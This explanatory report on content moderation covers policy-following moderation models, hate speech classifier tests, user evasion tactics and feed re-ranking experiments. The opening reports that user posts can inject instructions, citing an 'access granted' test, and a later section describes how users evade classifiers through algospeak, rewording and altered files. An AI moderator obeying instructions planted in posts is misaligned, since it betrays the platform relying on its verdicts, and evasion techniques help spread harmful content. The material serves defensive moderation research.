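People may try to influence the verdict by writing instructions to the model in their posts. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the models output "access granted" when the system message forbade it. The larger model resisted in 73% of these tests and the smaller one in 51%, and both did worse than the gpt-oss models they came from. OpenAI considers this less important because end users aren't supposed to talk to gpt-oss-safeguard. But on a social network, the user's message is a post by someone who may care a great deal about the verdict.

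### Cascades

A model that writes out its reasoning is too slow to run while a user waits for the feed. But a harm verdict doesn't depend on the viewer, so a platform can judge each post once and store the result. After a policy change, the platform has to rerun the model on any older posts it wants the new rules to cover.

Judging every post once is still expensive. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to run 4,000 posts through Google's Gemini 3.5, or about 1.2 cents per post. They collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from March to December 2025, roughly 3.7 million a day. At that price, Bluesky would pay about $45,000 a day. Gemma 4, an open model they ran themselves, processed 49 posts with images per minute, so Bluesky would need more than 50 such setups running constantly. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b uses only 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters at a time, according to Microsoft's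 *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, so it should be cheaper to run than a dense model of its size, although its reasoning adds to the cost.

Replacing the rules with past decisions doesn't save money either. Gemini 3.5 did about as well with examples of moderated posts as with the full written policy, but the examples made Gemma 4 six and a half times slower. KuaiMod avoids this expense by learning from its cases during training.

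To save computing power on subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only that content. Safety reasoning has still used up to 16% of all computing power in some launches. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that could serve as the first stage. It is 23 to 90 times smaller than its competitors and came within 1.7 F1 points of the best at judging chatbot prompts.

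In the earlier example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts are harmful. Suppose a cheap classifier passes on 95% of the harmful posts and 5% of the harmless ones. The expensive model then reads 950 harmful and 49,950 harmless posts. If it flags 90% of the harmful posts it reads and 2% of the harmless ones, it catches 855 harmful posts and wrongly flags 999, for a precision of 46%. If it read every post and flagged them at the same rates, it would catch 900 harmful posts but wrongly flag 19,980, for a precision of 4%. If an expensive verdict costs 100 times as much as a cheap one, the cascade costs about 6% as much as using the expensive model on every post.

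The gain in precision would be smaller in practice because when one model wrongly flags a harmless post, the other is more likely to do so too. A platform can save more by letting the cheap classifier also decide the obvious violations, so that only doubtful posts go to the second model. OpenAI recommends something similar in its guide.

A cascade loses some of the flexibility that makes written policies attractive, because its first-stage classifier still has fixed categories. If the platform adds a rule against a new kind of post, the second-stage model can apply it within minutes, but only to posts the classifier passes on. Sending a random sample of all posts to the second-stage model would reveal some of what the classifier misses, and those verdicts could help retrain it.

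### Where written rules are worth the cost

A small forum that wants to ban talk of cheating in a video game probably has no labelled examples, but its moderators can write a policy in an afternoon. Large platforms can test a new clause by running the model with the old and new versions of the policy on the same 10,000 posts and reading the ones whose verdicts change. For a stable category with plenty of labels, a dedicated classifier is cheaper, faster and often more accurate.

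Open models could also make moderation easier to check. Unlike X, which withholds its prompts, a platform that published its policy and used an unmodified open model could let outsiders reproduce its decisions. But people trying to evade the rules could also run the model and privately test drafts until one passed.

### The leading models in 2026

Several newer models follow written policies with far less computation. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" with yes or no. Its harm score is

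s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two answers. Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard's verdict, s can go straight into a penalty, although a score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of harm. In the developers' own tests, Shieldstral tied with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on ordinary text benchmarks, with an F1 of 84.9%, and trailed it on unfamiliar policies, with 91.3% to 94.1%.

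*AdaGuard* (October 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model that learns when reasoning is worthwhile. It came within 0.2 points of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b overall and beat every other dedicated moderation model on changing policies, though the general model Gemma 4 did slightly better on those policies. These too are the developers' own results.

Majumdar and colleagues ran the most realistic test, on 1,000 random Bluesky posts, of which they judged 27 harmful. Gemini 3.5 caught about two thirds of the harmful posts, and 55% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Bluesky's own system flagged no harmless posts but caught only 12% of the harmful ones. Shieldstral caught nearly all the harmful posts but flagged 34% of all posts, so only 7% of its flags were correct. A higher threshold would presumably reduce its false alarms. With so few harmful posts, small differences between the models could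 be due to chance, but Shieldstral had too many false alarms for chance to explain them.

No model clearly leads across these tests. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was the best of the five dedicated models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and the 20b version still matched or beat Shieldstral nine months after its release. Large general models do better when a policy is long or has many exceptions. Majumdar and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, so its precision on a real feed is unknown.

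## Hate speech classifiers: how they are tested and how users evade them

Shieldstral did well on its developers' benchmarks but flagged a third of an ordinary sample of Bluesky posts. Researchers have seen this happen with hate speech classifiers for years, and in response they have built tests that show which kinds of post a classifier gets wrong. These tests have exposed both missed hate speech and wrongly flagged posts. Some users find the same weaknesses by trial and error and use them to get past moderation.

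### What a held-out sample hides

Developers usually train a classifier on most of their labelled posts and measure its accuracy on the rest, the held-out sample. Both sets come from the same source and have the same labellers, so any quirk in the data appears in both. A classifier that relies on such a quirk therefore gets a good score.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) cites earlier research on a hate speech dataset in which 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones came from a single author, so a classifier could do well by recognising a writing style. In another dataset, HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained a neutral word for a marginalised group were labelled hate speech. A classifier that flagged every such sentence would be right 85% of the time on them, but it would also flag every harmless mention of these groups. Researchers cannot tell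 from the held-out score which rule a classifier has learned.

### HateCheck and its paired sentences

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses functional testing, a method from software engineering that checks one ability at a time with cases written for that purpose. The researchers drew up a list of 59 abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems punish people who quote abuse to object to it, so the researchers included tests of such replies, known as counter-speech.

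The researchers kept only abilities for which a reader could judge each case from a short English text alone and people agreed on the answer. This left 29 abilities and excluded humour, because people disagree about it. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful statements and 11 contain harmless ones. Five annotators checked each case, and 3,728 cases remained after the researchers discarded the ambiguous ones. Most come from templates, so the same sentence appears about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

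Each harmless case differs as little as possible from a hateful one. These two pairs are invented and milder than most of the real ones:

| | Hateful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Immigrants deserve to be laughed at." | "No immigrant deserves to be laughed at." |
| Quotation | "Muslims are a nuisance." | "My uncle said 'Muslims are a nuisance', and I told him to apologise." |

A classifier that flags both sentences in the first pair detects an insult near a group's name but misses the word that reverses the meaning. One that flags both in the second pair can't distinguish making an insult from reporting one, so it will penalise people who argue against hate. One that flags neither sentence in a pair may recognise hate only when it contains a slur or a threat.

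Röttger and colleagues tested two versions of Google's language model BERT, each fine-tuned on a popular hate speech dataset. They also tested two commercial services, Google's Perspective and a rival, SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of cases that three of these classifiers got right. Reclaimed slurs are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with affection or pride.

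| Test | BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly stated hatred of a group | 88.6 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate | 12.8 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

SiftNinja hardly flagged anything, so its 96.2% accuracy on negated hate is not evidence that it recognizes negation. BERT and Perspective could recognize harmless swearing, but not harmless uses of slurs or quoted insults. About 69% of the test cases are hateful, so flagging every case would have been more accurate overall than either version of BERT, which scored 63% and 60%.

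The version of BERT in the table also classified only 35% of the template sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. Its average F1 of 71% on its own held-out sample did not reveal this gap.

### An audit of five commercial services

Many websites buy moderation from a larger company instead of training their own classifier. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024, using four datasets in which half the texts were hateful. The table shows the error rates on two of these datasets. Civil Comments consists of long comments with mostly explicit abuse. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences that express hate indirectly, without slurs.

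| Service | Explicit: wrongly flagged | Explicit: missed | Indirect: wrongly flagged | Indirect: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's 33.2% is probably a mistake in the paper, because the 70.3% accuracy listed beside it implies that OpenAI missed about 54% of the indirect hate.

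Perspective's results show how much testing on familiar data can overstate a classifier's performance. Its developer, the Google unit Jigsaw, reported an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out data. (AUC is the chance that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one.) Hartmann and colleagues also found an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw had published. On the other three datasets, the AUC was between 0.70 and 0.83.

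The services' errors varied by group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The researchers also replaced the name of a majority group with that of a minority in otherwise identical sentences. The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The services showed little or no such bias against Asian and Latin American people, but were more likely to miss hate directed at these groups. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of such hate.

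### Language models as moderators

Jigsaw has since deprecated Perspective, and platforms are turning to large language models, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026). For *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four such models from Chinese developers in September 2026. Averaged over hateful and harmless cases, each model got more than 95% right, compared with about 69% for Perspective in 2020. The model that did worst on quoted counter-speech still got 84% of it right.

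Wang and Song then compared the models' verdicts on 421 sentences that differed only in the group they named. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hate against other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often. The reasons the models gave, which may not be reliable, also differed. Hy4 called one statement of contempt an attack on a protected group when it was about trans people, but personal dislike when it was about women. It made this kind of switch in 22 of the 30 sentences about women that it missed.

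Editing the policy that a model reads may not fix this. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gap for women shrank to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The definition mentions national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 began to pass hateful statements about immigrants that it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants weren't listed.

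Reclaimed slurs remain hard for classifiers to judge. Chance and Chang tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. They measured the systems' agreement with these labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the three slurs combined, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30, and nearly all scored below zero on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard, a model designed to check requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

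The test may have been harder for the systems than for the annotators, who labelled each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, information that a classifier given only the text doesn't have. Most of the systems were from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved the results of some systems but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma, another moderation model, improved partly by becoming more lenient, since its scores also fell for derogatory posts.

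### Dialects, languages and real feeds

Classifiers can also be biased against a dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the main evidence, which dates from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all of them. Some of the bias came from the annotators who labelled the tweets. They were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in.

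*Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added markers of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and found that four language models changed some of their verdicts on whether the texts were hate speech. The verdicts changed more often for some ethnicities than for others.

Languages other than English have fewer tests and weaker classifiers. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) adds functional tests for Southeast Asian ones. *Multilingual HateCheck* omits reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalent of the English cases, so a classifier can pass without being tested for one of the worst faults found in English classifiers.

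Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, compared how well hate speech classifiers perform on functional tests and on a real feed. They randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from all those posted on one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each tweet. They measured average precision, which is a classifier's precision averaged over every level of recall. Across the classifiers and samples, it was 87.2% on HateCheck's functional tests, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

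Much of that drop occurs because hate is rare on a real feed. But the classifiers also mistook offensive tweets for hateful ones. Tweets that were only offensive made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample of 20,000.

The best classifiers averaged 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. By country, they scored 42.9% for India and 9.1% for Kenya, although hateful tweets were about eight times as common in the Indian sample.

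### Three kinds of evasion

The first kind is coded language, often called algospeak. Users respell a word or replace it with another so that readers understand it but the moderation model doesn't detect it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a trade-off in which the more a writer changes a message, the less likely a classifier is to catch it, but beyond some point most readers can't follow it either. Someone who wants a large audience therefore can't disguise a message completely, and moderators can also learn a code that many people understand.

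Altering spelling used to be an effective way to evade classifiers. In HateCheck, Perspective caught almost all plainly stated hatred but only 68% to 89% of hateful statements with altered spelling, depending on the type of alteration. The version of BERT in the table above fell from 89% to between 44% and 70%. Newer systems seem less vulnerable. Hartmann and colleagues examined a sample of the hate that commercial services had missed, and altered spelling explained at most 3% of it for any service. In Wang and Song's test, the respelled sentences that Hy4 missed tended to be ones it also missed in plain spelling, so the respelling probably didn't cause the misses.

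Users can still evade classifiers by changing the words altogether. Indirect hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses that Hartmann and colleagues examined, and unfamiliar names for the targeted group made up another 8% to 15%. Pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" also lowered the services' scores. Language models may make rewording easier, since *HateBench* (2025) found that classifiers had trouble with hate written by newer models.

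The second kind of evasion relies on context outside the text. A harmless caption and a harmless photograph can be insulting when posted together, and a reply such as "all of them" may be a joke or a threat depending on the post above it. HateCheck excludes such cases by design. In the random tweets, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues found many high-scoring replies that might have been hateful but couldn't be judged from the text alone.

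The third kind targets matching, which platforms use to block reposts of images and videos that moderators have removed. The platform stores a short numerical fingerprint of each removed file and compares new uploads with it. An exact fingerprint no longer matches if the file changes at all, so platforms also use fingerprints that stay similar when images look similar, and they choose how close a match must be. A loose setting catches more altered copies but blocks more unrelated images. It can also block a news report that shows part of a banned video, because matching compares appearance, not purpose.

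### Coded language used for protection

People discussing eating disorders, sex education or sexual abuse also use coded language, because they fear a platform will demote them for using ordinary words. The fear is reasonable, because classifiers often flag a word regardless of how the writer uses it. Research cited by Hartmann and colleagues found that wrongful removal of posts about disability led people to censor themselves and withdraw.

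Suppose 3,000 posts a day contain a code word for self-harm. Of these, 300 encourage self-harm, and in the other 2,700 people talk about recovery or ask for help. If the platform trains its classifier to flag the word, it catches the 300 but wrongly flags the 2,700, a precision of 10%. Both groups then have a reason to switch to a new word. The platform can avoid this only if its classifier takes the rest of the post into account, and classifiers did this poorly in the tests of quotation and reclaimed slurs.

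### Defences and their limits

Platforms can't rely on a fixed public test to measure whether their defences work. Anyone can download HateCheck along with its answers, and Röttger and colleagues suggested that developers write training examples resembling the tests their classifier fails. This can fix a real weakness, but a good score afterwards may show only that the classifier has learned those examples. In HateCheck, 421 template sentences, each repeated for seven groups, produce 2,947 of the 3,728 cases. A classifier could get 79% of the test right just by memorising the labels of those 421 sentences.

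HateCheck had been public for more than five years when Wang and Song used it, so their four models may well have been trained on it. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the improvement since 2020 comes from memorisation. The gap for women is more trustworthy than the high overall scores, because memorising the answers would hide the gap rather than create it.

Fresh tests avoid this problem, and they can include new code words. But they are expensive. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues needed 36 trained annotators to label one day of tweets. Keeping a test secret keeps it useful for longer, but then outsiders can't check whether its labels are fair.

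Retraining a classifier on recent cases, as Kuaishou does daily with KuaiMod, helps it keep up with new words. But someone has to notice each new word first, and user reports may not reveal it. If the new labels mark everyone who uses a code word as an offender, the retrained classifier will repeat that mistake.

Signals from accounts and networks are harder to disguise than words. A user can change a spelling in a second, but building a new following takes longer, as does hiding that fifty accounts upload the same altered video within a minute. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which information about the sender and the context improved moderation, and such information might help with reclaimed slurs. But it can also lead a platform to judge users by their connections. Members of a support group follow one another and share a vocabulary, much as members of a hate group do. The changed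 verdicts in *Who Speaks Matters* are also a reason for caution about letting a model infer who is speaking.

Human reviewers can consider context that a classifier misses, provided the platform sends them the right posts. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, extended the study of the same day's tweets to 540,000 labelled ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets but also wrongly flagged many others, and no threshold gave an older classifier both high precision and high recall. Still, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best classifier for each language scored highest. Since 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, reviewers of that group would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22.

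The researchers simulated moderators who first reviewed the tweets that combined the highest hate scores with the most early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this approach would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar reduction, partly because the classifiers were worse at ranking Arabic tweets.

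Some platforms might prefer to send reviewers only the posts that a language model classifies with low confidence. How well this works depends heavily on the model. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the four models that Wang and Song tested, gave a confidence of at least 90% for 84% of its mistakes, so reviewers would never have seen most of them. Reviewers may also trust a score too much, and trained annotators often disagree about whether a post is hateful or just rude.

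Appeals can correct wrongful flags, but only when users know their posts were flagged, and users whose posts are demoted often don't. Successful appeals also make good training examples because they identify harmless posts that the classifier mistook for hate. But they are a biased sample, since people who have given up on the platform or switched to coded language don't appeal. A platform that counts its mistakes by successful appeals will therefore miss wrongful flags against these users.

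## Browser-extension experiments: re-ranking live feeds and measuring the cost in engagement

Tests on labelled posts measure how often a platform's classifier is wrong, but not how people react when the classifier changes their feed. Platforms measure those reactions with A/B tests, most of which they don't publish. Audits like the one Milli and colleagues ran on Twitter compare feeds that already exist, so they can't test a ranking that no platform offers. Some researchers have instead used browser extensions that rearrange a real feed before the user sees it. They can then measure how the new ranking affects people and how much engagement it loses.

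### How an extension takes over a feed

When someone opens X in a desktop browser, X's servers send the page a batch of posts as structured data. An extension can run code on the page that intercepts the batch before the posts appear. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used this method on the For You feed in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their extension sent each batch to the researchers' own server, which scored and reordered the posts. The extension then passed the reordered batch to the page, which displayed it as if it had come straight from X, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation.

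A batch typically held 35 posts, five of them adverts. An extension that only reorders posts therefore works with a short list that the platform has already chosen, much like the final re-ranking stage on Instagram Explore.

The server first used a small classifier to pick out political posts, which took about half a second. Piccardi and colleagues had trained the classifier on 45,000 posts labelled by GPT-4, and it had 92% precision and about 90% recall on 300 posts labelled by people. The server then sent the political posts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model chosen for its speed, which scored them for hostility. The server stored the scores of popular posts to reuse in other people's feeds. If the model took more than eight seconds to answer a question about a post, the server counted the answer as "no", so some hostile posts probably got through.

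All this added about three seconds when a participant first opened the feed. The researchers imposed the same delay on the control group, whose posts stayed in X's order. Otherwise people with re-ranked feeds might have used X less simply because it was slower.

### Eight yes-or-no questions

The scoring method came from an earlier laboratory study by Chenyan Jia and colleagues, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. They took eight attitudes that political scientists had identified as threats to democracy and asked a language model whether a post expressed each one:

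1. dislike of the other party's supporters
2. support for undemocratic practices
3. support for violence against the other party's supporters
4. support for undemocratic candidates
5. opposition to cooperation between the parties
6. distrust of people in general
7. unwillingness to have contact with the other party's supporters
8. biased evaluation of politicised facts

According to Piccardi and colleagues, the model agreed with trained annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. In the field experiment, each "yes" added one point, and a post with at least four points counted as hostile.

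A post can reach this threshold without supporting violence or anything undemocratic. Suppose someone writes, "You can't trust anyone these days, least of all that party's voters. They lie about the crime figures, and I won't have one in my house." The post expresses the first, sixth, seventh and eighth attitudes, so it scores four. Piccardi and colleagues found that these four attitudes tended to appear together. The eight questions count equally, so a call for violence adds no more to the score than a slanted account of the facts.

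To demote a hostile post, the server moved it down by

position × score × 10

places. A post in second place with a score of 4 fell by 80 places, and one with a score of 8 by 160. The median participant viewed 94 posts a day, so most people rarely scrolled far enough to reach the demoted posts. In practice the rule worked almost like a hard filter, although it removed nothing.

### Comparing posts two at a time

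The eight questions give each post a score on its own. A language model can instead compare two posts at a time and decide which is more harmful. This may suit the model better, because judging which of two insults is worse can be easier than placing either on a scale.

A program can turn these comparisons into a ranking with merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half, and combines them by repeatedly comparing the first remaining post in each and taking the less harmful one. Sorting the 30 non-advert posts in a batch takes at most 119 comparisons, while comparing every possible pair would take 435. With the eight questions, Piccardi and colleagues could put up to ten posts in each request, so 30 posts needed only 24 requests, all sent at the same time. Many of merge sort's comparisons depend on the results of earlier ones, which makes it hard to use while someone is waiting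 for a feed.

The model may also give inconsistent answers, such as rating post A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Comparing every pair and counting how often each post is rated worse still gives a usable order, but it requires all 435 comparisons.

Pairwise comparison has a more basic drawback for setting a limit on harm, which is that it ranks posts without measuring how harmful each one is. Among 30 holiday photographs, one will still rank as the most harmful, and the ranking doesn't show that all of them are fine. A platform could fix this by including a reference post that it considers barely acceptable and demoting everything that ranks as more harmful.

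### Ten days on X

Before this experiment, researchers working with Meta had tried giving people chronological feeds, removing reshared posts and demoting politically like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization, the hostility between supporters of opposing parties. But these changes altered feeds only in broad ways, and Piccardi and colleagues wanted to change how many openly hostile posts people saw.

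The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed the study. After three days with normal feeds, participants spent seven days in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group that kept the normal feed. One experiment, with 727 people, demoted hostile political posts in the treatment group's feeds. The other, with 529 people, inserted extra hostile posts near the top of the treatment group's feeds.

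Demotion reduced the number of hostile posts participants saw by 91% compared with the control group. Afterwards, participants whose feeds had hostile posts demoted rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on a 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer" (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more hostile posts rated them 2.48 degrees colder. The final version, published in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), reports an effect of two points in each direction, with no detectable difference between the parties.

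The two experiments support each other, though the similar size of their effects is a little odd because the first removed nine tenths of the hostile posts from view, while the second increased exposure to them by only 23%. The inserted posts were among the highest-scoring ones available, which may explain how a relatively small number had such an effect.

In short surveys that appeared in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness. Surveys after the experiment found no significant change in these emotions, so the benefit may have been brief. The experiment also doesn't show how long the warmer feelings lasted, because the researchers measured them the day after it ended.

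### How large a loss the experiment could have missed

Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in engagement. The table compares each group that received a changed feed with its own control group. The like and repost rates are the proportions of viewed posts that people liked or reposted.

| Measure | Hostile posts demoted | Control | Hostile posts added | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
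| Minutes on X per day | 42.2 | 46.8 | 41.3 | 44.4 |
| Sessions per day | 1.49 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.65 |
| Like rate | 4.15% | 4.96% | 5.46% | 4.48% |
| Repost rate | 0.46% | 0.74% | 1.07% | 0.52% |

People whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower spent 4.6 fewer minutes a day on X, about 10% less. A real loss of that size would matter to any platform. But time on X was also 7% lower among people who saw more hostile posts, which suggests that chance had a lot to do with both figures.

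After adjusting for people's earlier behaviour, the researchers estimated that demotion lowered the number of daily sessions by 0.04, with a confidence interval from a loss of 0.13 to a gain of 0.05. The true loss could therefore have been as much as 8% of the control group's sessions. The confidence intervals for likes and reposts were also wide enough that the like rate could have fallen by about a fifth and the repost rate by about a quarter.

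The preprint gives no confidence interval for the change in time spent. If the standard deviation was 50 minutes, which is plausible when some people use X for hours and others hardly at all, the margin of error was about 7 minutes. The true effect could then have been anything from a loss of 12 minutes to a gain of 3. With that standard deviation, an experiment would need nearly 180,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% loss of time. Adjusting for participants' earlier behaviour would reduce that number, but probably not to a size that university researchers can afford. Kuaishou, by contrast, reported changes of hundredths of a percent from its own A/B tests.

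The study's design may also have hidden a loss of engagement. The researchers paid participants $20, told them to use X every day and emailed them a reminder each evening. They also dropped people who had loaded the feed fewer than ten times. Someone who found the re-ranked feed dull might normally have stopped opening X, but participants had good reason to keep using it for ten days.

The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. It doesn't report how large the differences were or whether they could be due to chance. People may have given fewer likes because they viewed fewer posts.

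There is still reason to expect a small effect on likes. Before the feeds changed, participants liked 4.6% of the hostile political posts they viewed, 5.2% of other political posts and 4.3% of non-political ones. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of the feed, so replacing 91% of them with a typical mix of the other posts would lower the overall like rate by less than 0.01 percentage points. But people may spend time reading a quarrel without liking anything in it, so time spent could fall even if likes don't.

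### Five rankers on three platforms

The next experiment was longer and had more than seven times as many participants. From September 2024 to February 2025, Stray, Baker and colleagues (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) changed the feeds of people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a desktop computer. They analysed data from 9,386 people, each assigned at random to a control group or to one of five ranking programs, or rankers. The researchers chose two of the rankers themselves and selected the other three in a competition.

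| Ranker | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity, moral outrage and similar content |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans |
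| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings |

Only the second ranker deliberately demoted toxic posts. Two others replaced political posts, so they must have removed some hostile ones, but they also removed polite ones. The experiment as a whole is therefore better evidence about promoting constructive content than about limiting harmful content.

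The second ranker used classifiers from Google's Perspective to calculate

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Here "bridging" is the average of the constructive qualities, and "persuasion" covers traits such as scapegoating and moral outrage. A post scoring 0.6 for bridging, 0.2 for persuasion and 0.1 for toxicity gets 0.45. The formula leaves out predicted engagement, which mattered only because the platform had used it to choose the posts that reached the extension.

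Stray and colleagues had to drop several classifiers. The one for nuance mostly responded to comment length, and the ones for profanity, flirtation and sexually explicit language flagged too many constructive posts. That fits Perspective's poor results in tests of quoted insults and reclaimed slurs.

Averaged over the five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is a tiny effect. If polarization followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a changed feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person from the control group 50.8% of the time. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the roughly two degrees in the earlier X experiment, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party, while part of the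 1.5 degrees came from people cooling towards their own.

The result is also only just statistically significant. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and with that many, one false positive at the usual 5% level would not be surprising. The result is somewhat more credible because all five rankers moved polarization in the same direction. Two had significant effects on their own. Add News lowered polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, and the ranker that demoted toxic posts lowered it by 0.042.

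Uprank Bridging alone had no significant effect, but its results did not differ significantly from those of the other bridging ranker. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that demoting toxic posts made the difference.

### Whether engagement held up

The paper's full title includes the phrase "without Sacrificing Engagement", and the team announced the results as *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. On average, people with changed feeds spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Someone with the average change on all three would spend 0.25 fewer minutes (15 seconds) a day on them in total.

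The claim holds for X but not for the other two platforms. Facebook gains nothing when its users spend more time on X. A loss of 0.37 minutes would be just under 2% of a 20-minute day on Facebook and nearly 4% of a 10-minute one, so its importance depends on how long people were using Facebook to begin with. Facebook's executives chose a weaker demotion of posts rated "bad for the world" because they were concerned about falls in sessions, and they might well object to a loss of 2%.

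No single ranker kept time spent steady on every platform. Diverse Approval had no significant effect on time spent on Facebook or Reddit, but its users spent significantly less time on X. With the other four rankers, time spent appeared to fall on Facebook and Reddit and rise on X. The paper's abstract is more cautious than its title and concludes only that such ranking changes need not conflict with a platform's business.

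The increase on X is the most surprising result. If X's ranking were already as good as possible at keeping people on the site, any change by outsiders should reduce the time users spend there. Stray and colleagues infer that a platform can sometimes improve its feed for society without reducing the time people spend on it. Alternatively, people who found Facebook duller may have moved to X, since the extension changed all three feeds at once. X has since replaced its ranking system, so the gain might not appear today.

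The two bridging rankers moved the average post by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. A random shuffle moves the average post by about a third of the list's length, so these rankers moved posts almost as far as shuffling would. Yet the average change in time spent on each platform was under half a minute a day. This may be because the order of the first few dozen posts matters much less for time spent than which posts the platform chooses to include. If so, a limit on harm applied in the final re-ranking should have fairly little effect on time spent, at least while the list has enough harmless posts to fill the screen.

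Re-ranking could worsen users' experience as well as reduce the time they spend on a platform. Participants also answered questions about whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Their combined answers were 0.038 standard deviations worse than the control group's. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because those rankers showed people political posts from accounts they didn't follow. The ranker that demoted toxic posts did not significantly worsen people's experiences.

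### Why hiding toxic posts lost engagement

In the six-week experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding toxic posts clearly reduced the time people spent on the platforms. Two of the researchers, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and Mateusz Stalinski, later worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which calculated active time the same way. The method of measuring time is therefore unlikely to explain why the results differed.

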